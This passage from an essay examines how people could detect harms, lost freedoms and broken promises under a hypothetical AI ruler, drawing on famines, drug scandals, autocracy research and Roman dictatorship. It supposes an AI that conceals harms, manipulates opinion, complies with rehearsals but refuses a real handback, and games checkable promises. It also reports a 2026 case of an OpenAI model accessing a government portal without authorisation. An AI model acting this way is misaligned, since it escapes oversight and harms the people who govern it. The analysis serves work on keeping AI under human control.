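The refugees had experienced the famine themselves, while the visitors saw only what their hosts had arranged. Outsiders still believed the visitors, who were eminent and spoke of a whole country, more than the refugees, who could describe only their own villages. An AI ruler could stage much more convincing tours. People relying on unaided observation would have to trust witnesses from places they could not visit, and the famine suggests that this is difficult even when the witnesses are right.

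### Counting the dead twenty years later

The scale of the famine became clear only in the early 1980s, after Mao's successors released new population data. Demographers relied mainly on the 1982 census and a survey that year of more than 310,000 women aged 15 to 67, who listed all the children they had borne and said which were still alive.

The women's answers showed how many children had been born in each year. Researchers could then compare one census with the next to work out how many people must have died in between, and how many of those deaths officials had failed to register. They subtracted the deaths expected in normal years to get the famine's toll.

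Zhao and Reimondos consider the survey data free of the deliberate cover-up that distorted other sources. Each woman reported only what she knew from her own life, so the survey was like neighbours pooling their losses, but on a very large scale. It missed some of the worst cases, because no woman could report on a family in which all the women had died.

*Famine in China, 1958-61* (1984) estimated almost 30 million premature deaths and noted that the disaster had gone almost unrecognised abroad. Peng found about 14.2 million registered deaths above normal in 14 provinces with 61% of the population, and estimated roughly 23 million for the whole country. Ó Gráda writes that specialist demographers' estimates range from 18 to 32.5 million, and elsewhere cites a study that estimates 15 million.

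Historians working from party archives have given higher estimates. Yang estimates that about 36 million people starved. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, argues for at least 45 million, based partly on reports that local officials compiled in secret. One of these, by Sichuan's head of public security, recorded 10.6 million deaths in that province between 1958 and 1961. Ó Gráda objects that such reports do not separate famine deaths from ordinary ones, and that Dikötter assumed an implausibly low normal death rate of 10 per 1,000.

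The estimated toll depends heavily on the assumed normal death rate. In a population of 650 million, raising that rate by 1 per 1,000 removes 650,000 deaths a year from the toll. Raising it from 10 to 15 per 1,000 lowers the four-year toll by 13 million, even though the number of people who died is the same.

A small minority rejects the data altogether. Sun (2016), in *Population Change during China's "Three Years of Hardship" (1959-1961)*, points to large discrepancies in the official population statistics and to the unusual conditions in which officials recorded people's movements. Such errors could change the estimates, but they cast much less doubt on the survey of mothers, which did not depend on those records, or on the accounts of survivors.

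The twenty-year delay matters much more for a tripwire than whether 18 or 45 million people died. Any society that agreed to remove a ruler over mass death would have set its threshold far below either number.

### Famine in the news and hunger in the background

In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Amartya Sen and Jean Drèze used China's secrecy to argue that a free press and an active opposition protect a country from famine, because journalists report starvation and governments that face elections risk losing power if they ignore it. India suffered a terrible famine in Bengal in 1943 under British rule, but none on that scale after independence in 1947.

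Bengal shows what happens when newspapers exist but the government pressures them. The famine killed more than two million of the province's sixty million people. In May 1943, the minister for civil supplies, H. S. Suhrawardy, asked editors to preach that food was plentiful and to fight greed and panic. In July, with deaths already common, the British minister responsible for India told Parliament that there was no overall shortage. Officials blamed hoarders, but when Suhrawardy organised a search for hidden rice involving 100,000 committees, they found only about 100,000 tons in large hoards across the province.

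Everyone could see the starving, but people disagreed about whom to blame. Sen later gave speculation and panic a large role in his explanation of the famine. Ó Gráda uses the failed search as evidence that food was short, and argues that the authorities favoured the hoarding theory because it spared them from diverting ships and food from the war. A ruler with influence over the news may not need to hide a disaster if it can persuade people that someone else caused it.

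Drèze and Sen did not think that a free press protected people equally well from ordinary hunger. A famine gives reporters crowds of starving people and a sudden change to explain. A child who is always a little underfed, and who dies of diarrhoea at the age of two, gives them neither. To estimate how many lives India was losing in this quieter way, the two economists compared its annual death rate of 12 per 1,000 with China's 7 per 1,000 and applied the difference to India's population of 781 million in 1986:

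781 million × (0.012 − 0.007) ≈ 3.9 million deaths a year

At that rate, India lost more people every eight years or so than China lost in the entire famine, for which Drèze and Sen cited estimates of up to about 30 million.

The difference would have been very hard to see from inside India. Someone there with 600 acquaintances would have lost about seven a year, and someone in China with as many would have lost about four. But Indians had come to expect seven, and people who have lived with a hardship all their lives may not even complain about it. With no change to notice, they could discover the extra deaths only by comparing their country with another.

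The political scientist Olivier Rubin (2009) questioned both halves of Sen's argument. He examined Bihar in India in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, and concluded that famines had occurred in electoral democracies and that democratic politics had sometimes hindered the response. How much this weakens Sen's claim depends partly on what counts as a famine. Ó Gráda writes that public action, markets and food aid kept additional deaths very low in southern Africa in 2002 and Niger in 2005.

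Poverty also explains some of the famine deaths attributed to politics. China in the 1950s was among the poorest countries in the world, and Ó Gráda found that regional income and the size of the harvest shortfall together accounted for about half of the variation in famine deaths between provinces. Those provinces would have been just as vulnerable to a bad harvest even if a free press had exposed the deaths sooner.

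The figure of 3.9 million depends heavily on comparing India with China. Compared with a country whose death rate was 10 per 1,000, India would have had about 1.6 million excess deaths. Crude death rates also ignore age differences between the two populations, and the gap reflected health care and sanitation as well as food. The losses were still large, but people would have had to argue about the right comparison before they could agree that anything was wrong, whereas they can recognise that a famine is terrible without comparing countries.

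An AI ruler that wanted to stay in power would therefore have more reason to prevent famines than to reduce chronic hunger. Humans also can't see most of the suffering of farmed animals, or any that digital minds might have.

### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Two medicines make a smaller and clearer comparison, because each harm came from one identifiable product. One medicine caused an injury doctors had hardly ever seen, while the other caused more cases of one of the world's most common illnesses.

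The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. When they took it early in pregnancy, it could stop the baby's limbs from growing, so that hands or feet were attached almost directly to the body. About 10,000 affected babies were born worldwide, and many died in infancy. The condition was otherwise so rare that most doctors could expect never to see a case.

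Parents saw the injury at birth, but finding the cause took longer. The damage appeared months after the mother had taken thalidomide, and some people suspected fallout from nuclear tests. In 1961 Karl Schulte-Hillen, a lawyer whose son and niece had been born within weeks of each other with shortened arms, took his concerns to the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz. Lenz asked mothers what they had taken, and in November he warned the manufacturer, which withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks. In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride reported severe malformations in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with a normal rate of about 1.5% for birth defects.

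Lenz and McBride needed medical training and access to many patients, so their observation was not entirely unaided, but they did not need a clinical trial or advanced statistics. They noticed a strange injury and asked the mothers what they had in common. A family with two affected babies had already realised that something was badly wrong.

Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller from the American company Merck, went on sale in 1999. It increased the risk of heart attacks, mostly among people who were already at risk of one because of their age, so when a patient died, the family had no reason to suspect the pills.

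The first strong warning about Vioxx came from a trial of about 8,000 patients, whose results appeared in 2000. Of the patients who took Vioxx, 0.4% had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, and nobody could rule this out from the trial alone, because it had no placebo group. A later trial included one, and recorded 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 among 1,299 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

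David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the painkiller Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That is around ten times the number of babies thalidomide injured worldwide. But Americans were already having roughly a million heart attacks a year, so the drug raised the total by only 2% or 3%. If a thousand people each knew 600 others, with no overlap, they would have expected about 2,000 heart attacks among their acquaintances in a year. Only a rise of more than 4% would have stood out from chance, so even a thousand people pooling what they knew would probably have missed the harm.

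Thalidomide stayed on the market for about four years and Vioxx for a little over five, so rare and striking injuries, like those thalidomide caused, do not guarantee a quick response. They do let people find the cause by asking simple questions once they look for it. With Vioxx, researchers had to give some patients the drug and others a placebo, then wait for the results. People under an AI ruler could run such a trial of one of its policies only with the ruler's cooperation.

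## Lost freedoms

People usually discover that they have lost a freedom when somebody tries to use it. Someone who never travels, for example, may not know that the border has closed. A lost freedom is therefore easier to miss than hunger, which people feel without looking for it.

An AI ruler could take away the freedom to travel abroad in three ways. It could announce that nobody may leave. It could keep the right in law but let passport applications stall until people gave up. Or it could let everyone travel while keeping the power to stop anyone whenever it liked. Ordinary people would notice the announcement at once and might notice the stalled passports after some years, but they would not notice the power to stop them if the ruler never used it.

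### Freedoms openly abolished

A curfew is a good warning sign because a ruler has to tell everyone to stay indoors, so every household experiences it on the first night and knows who gave the order. A closed border is nearly as obvious to travellers, lorry drivers and families with relatives abroad. People don't need statistics to judge either one, because neither happens in normal times. They also know that everyone else has noticed, which makes it easier to act together.

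People would notice imprisonment by an AI ruler only if it affected a large share of the population. If the AI imprisoned 1% of a country's people, someone with 600 acquaintances would know about six of the prisoners. If it imprisoned 1,000 opponents in a country of 100 million, only about one such person in 170 would know any of them. The true share would probably be even lower, because opponents of a government tend to know each other.

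Open violence sometimes turns people against a ruler. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019), a study of how modern dictators keep power, cites 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government killed more than 25 people in response to an unarmed protest. The crackdown brought more people into the opposition in 30% of these cases, and members of the security forces defected in 17%. In most cases, then, people saw the killing but the opposition did not grow as a result. Defections would not help against an AI ruler whose police were machines.

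An open ban can also stop people from responding to it. People under curfew cannot easily meet, and those who would have organised a protest may already be in prison. A tripwire for lost freedoms therefore has to let people act on the first ban. Since governments also impose curfews during riots and epidemics, the tripwire needs a time limit too, such as one week without a public vote.

### Rulers who hide repression

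A ruler who understood all this would avoid open bans, and many human rulers do. Guriev and Treisman collected estimates of political killings and imprisonment under rulers who came to power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a non-democracy. Those who took power in the 2000s were much less violent than those who had done so a few decades earlier:

| Share of rulers with | Earlier group | Took power in the 2000s |
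|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in their peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

Better concealment could explain part of the recorded fall in killings. But Guriev and Treisman think the real fall was probably larger than the recorded one, because human rights groups and the media now report abuses more fully than they used to.

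A new type of ruler, the informational autocrat, stays in power mainly by convincing the public that he is competent. Open brutality would spoil that impression, so he prosecutes opponents for ordinary crimes. Recent rulers have used charges such as corruption, disrupting traffic and illegal elk hunting. Someone who heard that a critic of the government had gone to prison for poaching elk could not easily tell whether the charge was true.

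These rulers restrict the press in similarly quiet ways. In Singapore, Lee Kuan Yew won over shareholders in the main media companies. People could still buy newspapers, but the papers' own boards censored them. Hungarians could also still listen to the radio, but Viktor Orbán's government withheld state advertising from critical stations, which made it easier for its allies to buy them.

To check whether this works, Guriev and Treisman used the Gallup World Poll, which surveys about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. The poll includes a question on whether the country's media have a lot of freedom. Where the press was free, people with and without a degree gave the same answers. Where it was least free, people without a degree were up to 8 percentage points more likely to call it free. The gap fits the theory, but it is modest, and a degree is only a rough sign that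 someone is well informed. The comparison also doesn't show how many graduates were wrong.

In their model of such a regime, only a small informed elite can see whether the ruler is competent. The public judges by its living standards, the ruler's propaganda and whatever the elite manages to tell it, and it revolts if it decides the ruler is incompetent. The ruler therefore bribes or censors the elite. Guriev and Treisman showed in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an earlier version of the theory, that an incompetent ruler's reputation can improve even while living standards fall, although a large enough economic shock will still bring him down.

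The model suggests that an AI ruler could find this strategy easier than a human would. Manipulation stops working when the informed elite is too large to bribe or silence. If no human could follow an AI ruler's reasoning, hardly anyone could judge its competence directly. The AI might also be more persuasive than any human propagandist. But editors would still know when someone had stopped them from printing a story, and workers would still know they had lost their jobs. Guriev and Treisman note that Russia's government has tried to blame foreign enemies for bad economic news instead of censoring it.

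### Freedoms that few people use

An AI ruler might not need propaganda to hide the loss of a freedom that people seldom use. Suppose that one person in 10,000 tries to use some freedom each year, such as suing the government or founding a political party. The time until anyone could notice that it no longer works depends on how many people share what they know:

| Who is watching | Attempts a year | Average wait for an attempt |
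|---|---|---|
| One person with 600 acquaintances | 0.06 | 17 years |
| A town of 5,000 | 0.5 | 2 years |
| A city of 500,000 | 50 | 1 week |
| A country of 100 million | 10,000 | Less than 1 hour |

The town would see one attempt every two years, and a single failure would be weak evidence of a change. If 30% of attempts had always failed for ordinary reasons, two failures in a row would happen by chance 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and three in a row about 3% of the time. Three attempts would take about six years. A national register would show the change within days, but people could rely on it only if someone other than the ruler kept it.

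Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested how many people would use a freedom if someone gave it to them. China blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and *The New York Times*. In late 2015 the economists recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside the 331 who already had a way around the blocks, and gave two-thirds of the others 18 months of free access to a tool that bypassed them.

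Two-thirds of the students were also encouraged to read foreign news. For two months they got newsletters about blocked news sites, and for the next two months quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Anyone with the tool could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

Among students who had the tool but no encouragement, only 55% ever activated it. The others had probably not overlooked the offer, since 86% of the students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated it within a week. Even among active users of the tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. As a group, active users spent about half their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

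The quizzes had much more effect than the newsletters. Students who had both the tool and the encouragement began reading the newspaper's site and kept reading it for more than a year after the payments stopped. About 23% of them paid to renew their access when the free subscription ended. Compared with students without the tool, they knew more about censored events, were more pessimistic about China's economy and less satisfied with its government, and were more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

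Chen and Yang concluded that the students had underestimated how useful uncensored news would be to them. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. Fear does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because such small payments would hardly have overcome it. Most of the students were not naive about their government either. Before the experiment, about 69% said they did not completely trust it, and a method that hid individual answers gave almost the same figure.

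News also spread slowly between students. When one student learned of a censored event by reading foreign news, a roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this was too little to inform the whole student body unless many more students started reading foreign news. Their data covered only roommates, so they may have missed some of the spread.

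The experiment is better evidence about freedoms that people have never had than about freedoms that a ruler takes away, because China had been blocking foreign sites since these students were children. People seem to react differently when they lose something they already use. Chen and Yang cite research finding that China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014 led many Chinese users to get around it and then visit other banned sites for the first time. In their own study, students who realised in April 2016 that China had blocked *The Economist* spent more time reading it.

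An AI ruler could therefore safely abolish a popular freedom only after people had stopped using it. People who grew up afterwards would have no reason to miss it, much as those who have always been a little hungry may not complain.

### Using freedoms as a test

People could shorten the wait by using their freedoms on purpose. The town of 5,000 could choose a resident by lot each month to sue the government, apply for a passport or publish a complaint. There would then be 12 attempts a year at a chosen freedom instead of one every two years. If the ruler blocked every attempt, the town would find out in the first month. If it blocked one in ten, all 12 attempts in a year would still succeed about 28% of the time (0.9¹²), but 36 attempts over three years would all succeed only about 2% of the time. Chen and Yang's quizzes suggest that a small payment could get people started, and that some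 would carry on without it.

The ruler could defeat such a test by recognising it. If the town always sent a volunteer on the first Monday of the month, the ruler could let the volunteers through and stop everyone else. The residents would have to choose the day and the person unpredictably, and ask for things the ruler might want to refuse. For example, they would need to try publishing evidence of the ruler's mistakes, because a ruler that blocked such evidence might still let them publish a recipe.

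Other freedoms are too costly or dangerous to test regularly. A person can test the right to a fair trial only by facing a charge, and a town that went on strike every month to check that it still could would soon be poor. The first person to discover that criticism has become a crime may learn this by being imprisoned, and the neighbours might hear only of an unrelated charge, such as poaching.

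### Noticing without acting

Even people who clearly recognise an attack on their freedoms may tolerate it. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked 1,691 American voters to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature, who differed in party, policies, age, profession and other ways. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, for example that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or prosecute journalists who accused him of misconduct without revealing their sources.

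One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of the same people had correctly rated such practices as undemocratic. But when a candidate adopted one, his share of the vote fell only from 50% to 38.3%. In pairs that resembled real elections, with the usual combinations of party and policy, the loss was just 3.5 percentage points. That would be enough to decide a very close race, but a candidate who could otherwise expect 60% would still win comfortably. Only about 13% of voters were willing to switch to the other party over their own candidate's undemocratic position.

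The candidates were imaginary, and most of their positions were small steps that politicians can defend as legal. Voters might punish a cancelled election more severely. But a real event in Montana gave similar results. On the eve of a special election for Congress in 2017, one of the candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Voters crossed party lines to oppose the attacker only in politically moderate precincts.

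*Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), a Yale University news release, quotes Svolik as saying that ordinary surveys don't show whether people will act on democratic values when doing so means giving something up. People could lose far more by acting against an AI ruler than by voting for a party they dislike. If the AI had doubled their incomes, they might recognise a new restriction on the press as wrong and still prefer to keep both the ruler and the money. This is a good reason to decide in advance what would trigger action and who will act, since people can commit themselves more easily before they know what they would have to give up.

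### Whether democratic decline appears in plain facts

Specialists in democracy disagree about whether it has declined worldwide. Much of the evidence for a decline comes from the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, which asks experts to score each country on questions such as whether its elections are free and fair. Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* reports that V-Dem counted 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023, up from 11 in 2003.

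Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in facts that take little judgement to establish, and found hardly any. Ruling parties had lost elections at roughly the same rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, 60 of the 234 leaders who reached a term limit tried to evade it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in prison had risen since about 2000, but the number murdered for their work had fallen since about 2008.

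The political scientists Little and Meng considered two explanations for the mismatch. Experts might have become harsher judges because they read so much about democratic decline, or leaders might have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would detect. Little and Meng thought the experts' changing standards explained at least part of the mismatch. They argued that if leaders had become better at quietly rigging the system, they should also have been winning more elections.

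V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), describing a trade-off between covering everything that democracy involves and avoiding bias. Little and Meng's facts mostly concern elections, so they can miss cases where a country keeps changing its government while its people lose the freedom to speak or assemble. The result also depends on how countries are weighted. When Little and Meng weighted them by population, their index fell from about 2018, though mainly because of India and China.

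*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), another paper in the debate, used observable facts to predict the experts' scores. It found a decline that began later and was milder than some of the original scores implied. Everyone in the dispute agrees that democracy is declining in at least some countries, as Little and Meng wrote at the end of *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024).

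The dispute concerns a worldwide average, which ordinary people don't need to know. Little and Meng themselves accept that democracy has eroded in Hungary and Venezuela. But their best indicator, whether ruling parties still lose elections, could fail completely under an AI ruler. Voters might replace their government every four years while each new government signed whatever the same AI recommended. The elections would be fair and the indicator would look excellent, even as people lost control through what researchers call gradual disempowerment.

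### Freedom by permission

In the cases so far, somebody is eventually refused something. That does not happen in Pettit's best-known example of domination, a slave whose kind master never beats him, gives him no orders and lets him go wherever he likes. Pettit considers him unfree because everything he does depends on the master's continued permission, even though the slave is as free as anyone else judged by what the master does.

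Suppose two towns have equally good AI rulers, and people in both travel, publish and protest as they please, but only one town's residents could overrule their AI. Daily life would be identical in both towns, but on Pettit's view only the town that could overrule its AI would be free.

One objection is that power does no harm if nobody ever misuses it. If the second town's ruler governed well for a thousand years, nobody would starve, go to prison or miss a journey because of the ruler's power. Calling this arrangement a catastrophe would put it in the same class as a famine.

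Pettit answers that people who live at someone's mercy have to adapt their behaviour to that person. The slave watches his master's moods, flatters him and keeps some opinions to himself. Pettit also rejects the idea that the slave is free as long as the master is unlikely to interfere. If that were true, the slave could free himself by becoming a better flatterer. Flattery might make his life more comfortable, but the master would still be in charge.

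The point about behaviour gives people something to observe, since they can notice themselves speaking more cautiously. It applies less well to an AI ruler indifferent to flattery and criticism, because people would gain nothing by being careful. The argument about flattery does not depend on such signs, but it concerns what freedom is, which no observation could settle. A person could fully accept the argument and still think a famine was far worse.

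Even people who reject Pettit's view have a practical reason to worry about unused power. A ruler that has behaved well for decades could change, or a less kind system could replace it, and by then people might be unable to resist. Rost points out that the usual remedies for domination are to rewrite an institution's mandate or replace its officials. These remedies do not apply when the domination comes from the gap in ability between the ruler and everyone else.

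The residents of the second town might test whether they still controlled their AI by overruling it on something minor, such as the route of a road. If it complied, they would not know whether it had to or had chosen to. It could comply a hundred times and still refuse to return power when they asked for it. To find out before then, they would have to check whether they could physically switch it off, which they could not tell from how well it governs.

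## Broken commitments

An AI ruler could make promises to the people it governs, such as stepping down on a certain date or leaving a town's food store alone. If it broke a promise, people could treat the breach as a signal to act, even if nobody had suffered yet.

Suppose an AI ruler manages the food of a town of 5,000 and promises that the town's silo will always hold enough grain for 180 days. If each resident eats half a kilogram a day, the town needs 2.5 tonnes a day, so the reserve is 450 tonnes. The residents paint a line inside the silo at that level. Later they find the grain below the line, with about 300 tonnes left. That is enough to feed the town for about 120 days, but the ruler has already broken its promise.

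To recognise a rise in deaths, people need to know how many deaths are normal, but the residents can recognise a broken commitment by comparing the result with the level the ruler promised. They don't have to agree about what a good society is. And since the ruler named the level before anything went wrong, they can disregard its claim in March that 300 tonnes is enough.

If a governing AI promised to keep a silo full of grain and people found it empty, they might still wonder whether thieves or a bad harvest were the cause. A promise about the AI's own conduct, such as issuing no orders after 31 December, leaves much less room for other explanations, but conduct is often harder to observe than the amount of grain in a silo.

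### What makes a promise checkable

Ordinary people can check a promise if it meets four requirements:

1. Its text is public, and people hold copies that the ruler cannot alter.
2. It has a date or a condition with a yes-or-no answer.
3. People can see the result for themselves.
4. It has no exception that only the ruler can interpret.

A promise to reopen the border by 1 June, unless security requires otherwise, meets all of these conditions but the last. If the border were still closed on 2 June, the ruler would say that security required it. If nobody but the ruler could assess the threat, travellers could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

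Many human laws contain vague exceptions like this one, and courts decide what they mean. That works when judges can follow the arguments on both sides. But an AI ruler could make an argument about security that no judge is able to assess.

Most of what people want from a ruler is hard to express in this form. "Respect human autonomy" sounds like a sensible commitment, but it has no date and no yes-or-no condition, and a ruler could defend almost any policy as respecting autonomy properly understood. People could replace it with narrower promises:

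| Checkable promise | How people could check it | What the ruler could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Any adult may refuse a medical treatment and keep their job and home | Patients who refuse see what happens to them | Frighten patients into agreeing |
| Anyone may move to another town without asking permission | People move | Put all the jobs in one town |
| Each town votes on its school in June, and the ruler carries out the result by September | Residents vote, then visit the school | Choose the options on the ballot |

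The three promises leave out much of what the vague wording covers. A ruler that manipulated everyone into wanting what it wanted would keep all three, although many people would call that the worst possible failure to respect autonomy. Pettit's kindly master could keep them too. The vague wording also covers situations that nobody has thought of yet. A society could retain it as a statement of purpose to guide people when they write new promises, but it would be a poor test of whether the ruler had failed.

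### A breach that the public could not see

An AI can break a clear rule without producing a result that people could see. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model, which the company's researchers were using to study public spending on medicine, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The model governed nobody, but it broke a rule that everyone understands, and the public could not have noticed.

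It accessed both public and non-public files, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The portal held statistics, and the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said that no individual's medical data had been accessed and called the impact relatively minor, in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Patients saw their doctors as usual. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

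| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
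| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, so the company itself may not have known about it for up to eight weeks. It then took another four weeks to write to the agency. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, the day its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers, the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

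The government set up a taskforce and in November accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it has not published the full report. It also plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). "Rapidly" is not yet defined precisely enough for a yes-or-no judgement of whether a company has complied. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that officials were advised to consider reporting deadlines, but the recommendations contain no rule or start date.

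If the law had required companies to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. Officials could have shown from the company's records that it was late. The public would still have seen nothing unusual on 15 August, because only OpenAI knew that it had discovered a breach. A duty to publish a list of incidents on the first of every month would help a little, since anyone could notice a missing list, though they couldn't tell if a published one was false.

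### The Roman dictatorship

Romans could check a dictator's promise much more easily, because they only had to see whether he left office on time. They appointed a dictator for a particular task, most famously to fight a war but sometimes just to hold elections, and by tradition he served for six months at most. Custom required him to resign early if he finished the task, as Cincinnatus did after sixteen days.

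Historians doubt some of this. Many details of Cincinnatus's life may be legend, and in the historian Livy's account, one dictator objects to a six-month limit as improper. But most dictators seem to have given up their powers quickly.

If a Roman dictator had stayed in office past the six-month limit, anyone in the street could have known without judging how he had run the war. He went about with 24 attendants carrying bundles of rods and axes, twice as many as a consul, one of the two magistrates who normally led the state. People also had some means to respond, because the consuls and the Senate stayed in office under him and he needed the Senate's approval to draw on the treasury.

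The Romans stopped appointing dictators at the end of the third century BC, but the general Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, just after winning a civil war. A new law made him dictator to reorganise the state, set no end date and approved the killings of his enemies that he had already ordered. Romans could see what kind of ruler he was, but they could not catch him overstaying his term because it had no limit. He resigned voluntarily within about three years.

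Julius Caesar's terms as dictator grew longer each time. He held the office for eleven days in 49 BC and then for about a year from 48 BC. In 46 BC he received a ten-year term, twenty times the traditional maximum, and early in 44 BC he became dictator for life. A Roman waiting for Caesar to overstay a term would never have seen it happen, because a longer grant kept replacing the shorter one. The warning was the change in the terms. A group of senators acted on it and killed him a few weeks after the last grant, but more civil wars followed and the Republic never recovered.

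An AI ruler could also remove a deadline lawfully, so people should treat any attempt to extend it as a tripwire, unless the original text allowed the extension. Rost cites Ferejohn and Pasquino's point that emergency powers modelled on Rome's generally have stronger mechanisms for granting power than for getting it back.

### Mandates that expire

Rost specifies an AI authority and tests it against political theory. The authority has a limited field, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and it expires unless they periodically reauthorise it. Rost does not recommend such an arrangement and doubts that its limits would hold.

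How well people could check reauthorisation depends on what happens if nobody votes. Suppose the mandate ends at midnight on 31 December unless a majority has voted to renew it. On 1 January, people know whether they voted yes and whether the ruler is still setting their taxes. If the mandate instead continues until somebody revokes it, the ruler can cancel or delay a vote without changing daily life.

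Even with the stricter rule, people would learn most when the ruler lost a vote. If it won ten votes in a row, it would have kept its promise to hold them, but nobody would know whether it would leave after a defeat.

People could learn more from a promise to hand back any decision on request, because they could choose when to test it and which decision to ask for, and the ruler would have to give up something it might want to keep. This is probably the most informative promise an AI ruler could make, because people can correct most other failures as long as the ruler keeps this promise.

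### Whether people could take decisions back

Some writers on handoff think handback is likely enough that people should not dismantle their own institutions while AI systems are in charge. One critic agrees but thinks keeping the institutions is not enough, because a parliament or ministry can still formally exist after its members have lost the skill to govern.

A city council that used to plan its own bus routes might now choose between plans that an AI draws up. The first councillors notice that one plan will fail in snow, because they once made that mistake themselves. Their successors ask sensible questions, and their meetings sound as competent as before, but they have never had to find a route that works. The critic adds that people tend to hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that taught them judgement. If the AI does well, nothing exposes their loss of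 judgement, and paying people to practise work that the AI does better looks wasteful.

This argument is too strong if it means that people can judge only what they can do. Diners who cannot cook still know when they have had a bad meal. But they would struggle to judge a recipe by reading it, and they could not take over the kitchen, which is the equivalent of what handback requires.

The loss could also come on schedule. Suppose that 1,000 people can run a country's power grid on the day of the handoff, that running it takes 400, and that they retire evenly over the next 30 years with nobody replacing them:

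people left after t years = 1,000 × (1 − t ÷ 30)

The number falls to 400 after 18 years. From then on the ruler could sincerely offer to return the grid, but people would have to decline. They would probably reach that point earlier, since those who remained would be out of practice.

To prevent this, people would have to keep doing some of the work themselves, for example by running one region's grid without the AI for a month each year. They would lose some efficiency in every year that went well.

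### Why rehearsals prove little about the ruler

A month without the AI would also let people rehearse taking back control. If the region lost power because nobody could balance the electrical load, people would learn that they could no longer run the grid without the AI. They would also learn much more about the AI if it refused to step aside than if it complied.

Suppose that people think there is a 70% chance that their ruler would return power whenever asked, a 20% chance that it would refuse every request, and a 10% chance that it would comply with rehearsals but refuse a real demand. Before any rehearsal, the chance of a real refusal is 30%. After the ruler complies once, people can rule out the ruler that refuses everything, and the chance becomes

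10% ÷ (70% + 10%) = 12.5%

One rehearsal was therefore well worth holding. But if the ruler complies in a hundred more, the chance stays at 12.5%, because the ruler would comply in rehearsals under both remaining possibilities.

People also could not tell from a rehearsal why the ruler had complied. Rost suggests that a very capable AI might accept correction because keeping people's trust helps it govern, and such an AI might stop accepting correction when it no longer needed that trust.

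Human institutions can also be hard to judge by results alone. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action, and the European Commission withdrew it. As Rost recounts, the Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked political support in the Council, where national governments vote, and not because it accepted the objections. The rules would have let it go ahead despite them. An onlooker who saw only the objections and the withdrawal could easily have concluded that the parliaments had made the Commission back down.

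People would get better evidence by asking the ruler to give up some of its power permanently. They could take back one region's grid for good, and then ask for the next region's. A ruler that wanted to keep power would eventually have to refuse or lose it. But it could first give up several regions that did not matter to it, so people should ask early for whatever they would need to resist it, such as the controls of its electricity supply.

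### Keeping the letter and defeating the purpose

The economist Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize for work on contracts, studied incomplete contracts, which cannot cover every situation. Much then depends on who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out. In 1997 Hart and two colleagues applied this idea to private prisons. A government can specify the number of cells fairly easily, but not how well the guards treat prisoners, so a contractor can save money by hiring worse guards without breaking the contract.

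The ruler with the silo could likewise keep the grain up to the line but let it rot, or close the only mill. The residents could add clauses about mould and mills, but a ruler much cleverer than they are would find gaps faster than they could close them. With 500 clauses, they would need a lawyer, or the ruler itself, to tell them whether it had complied.

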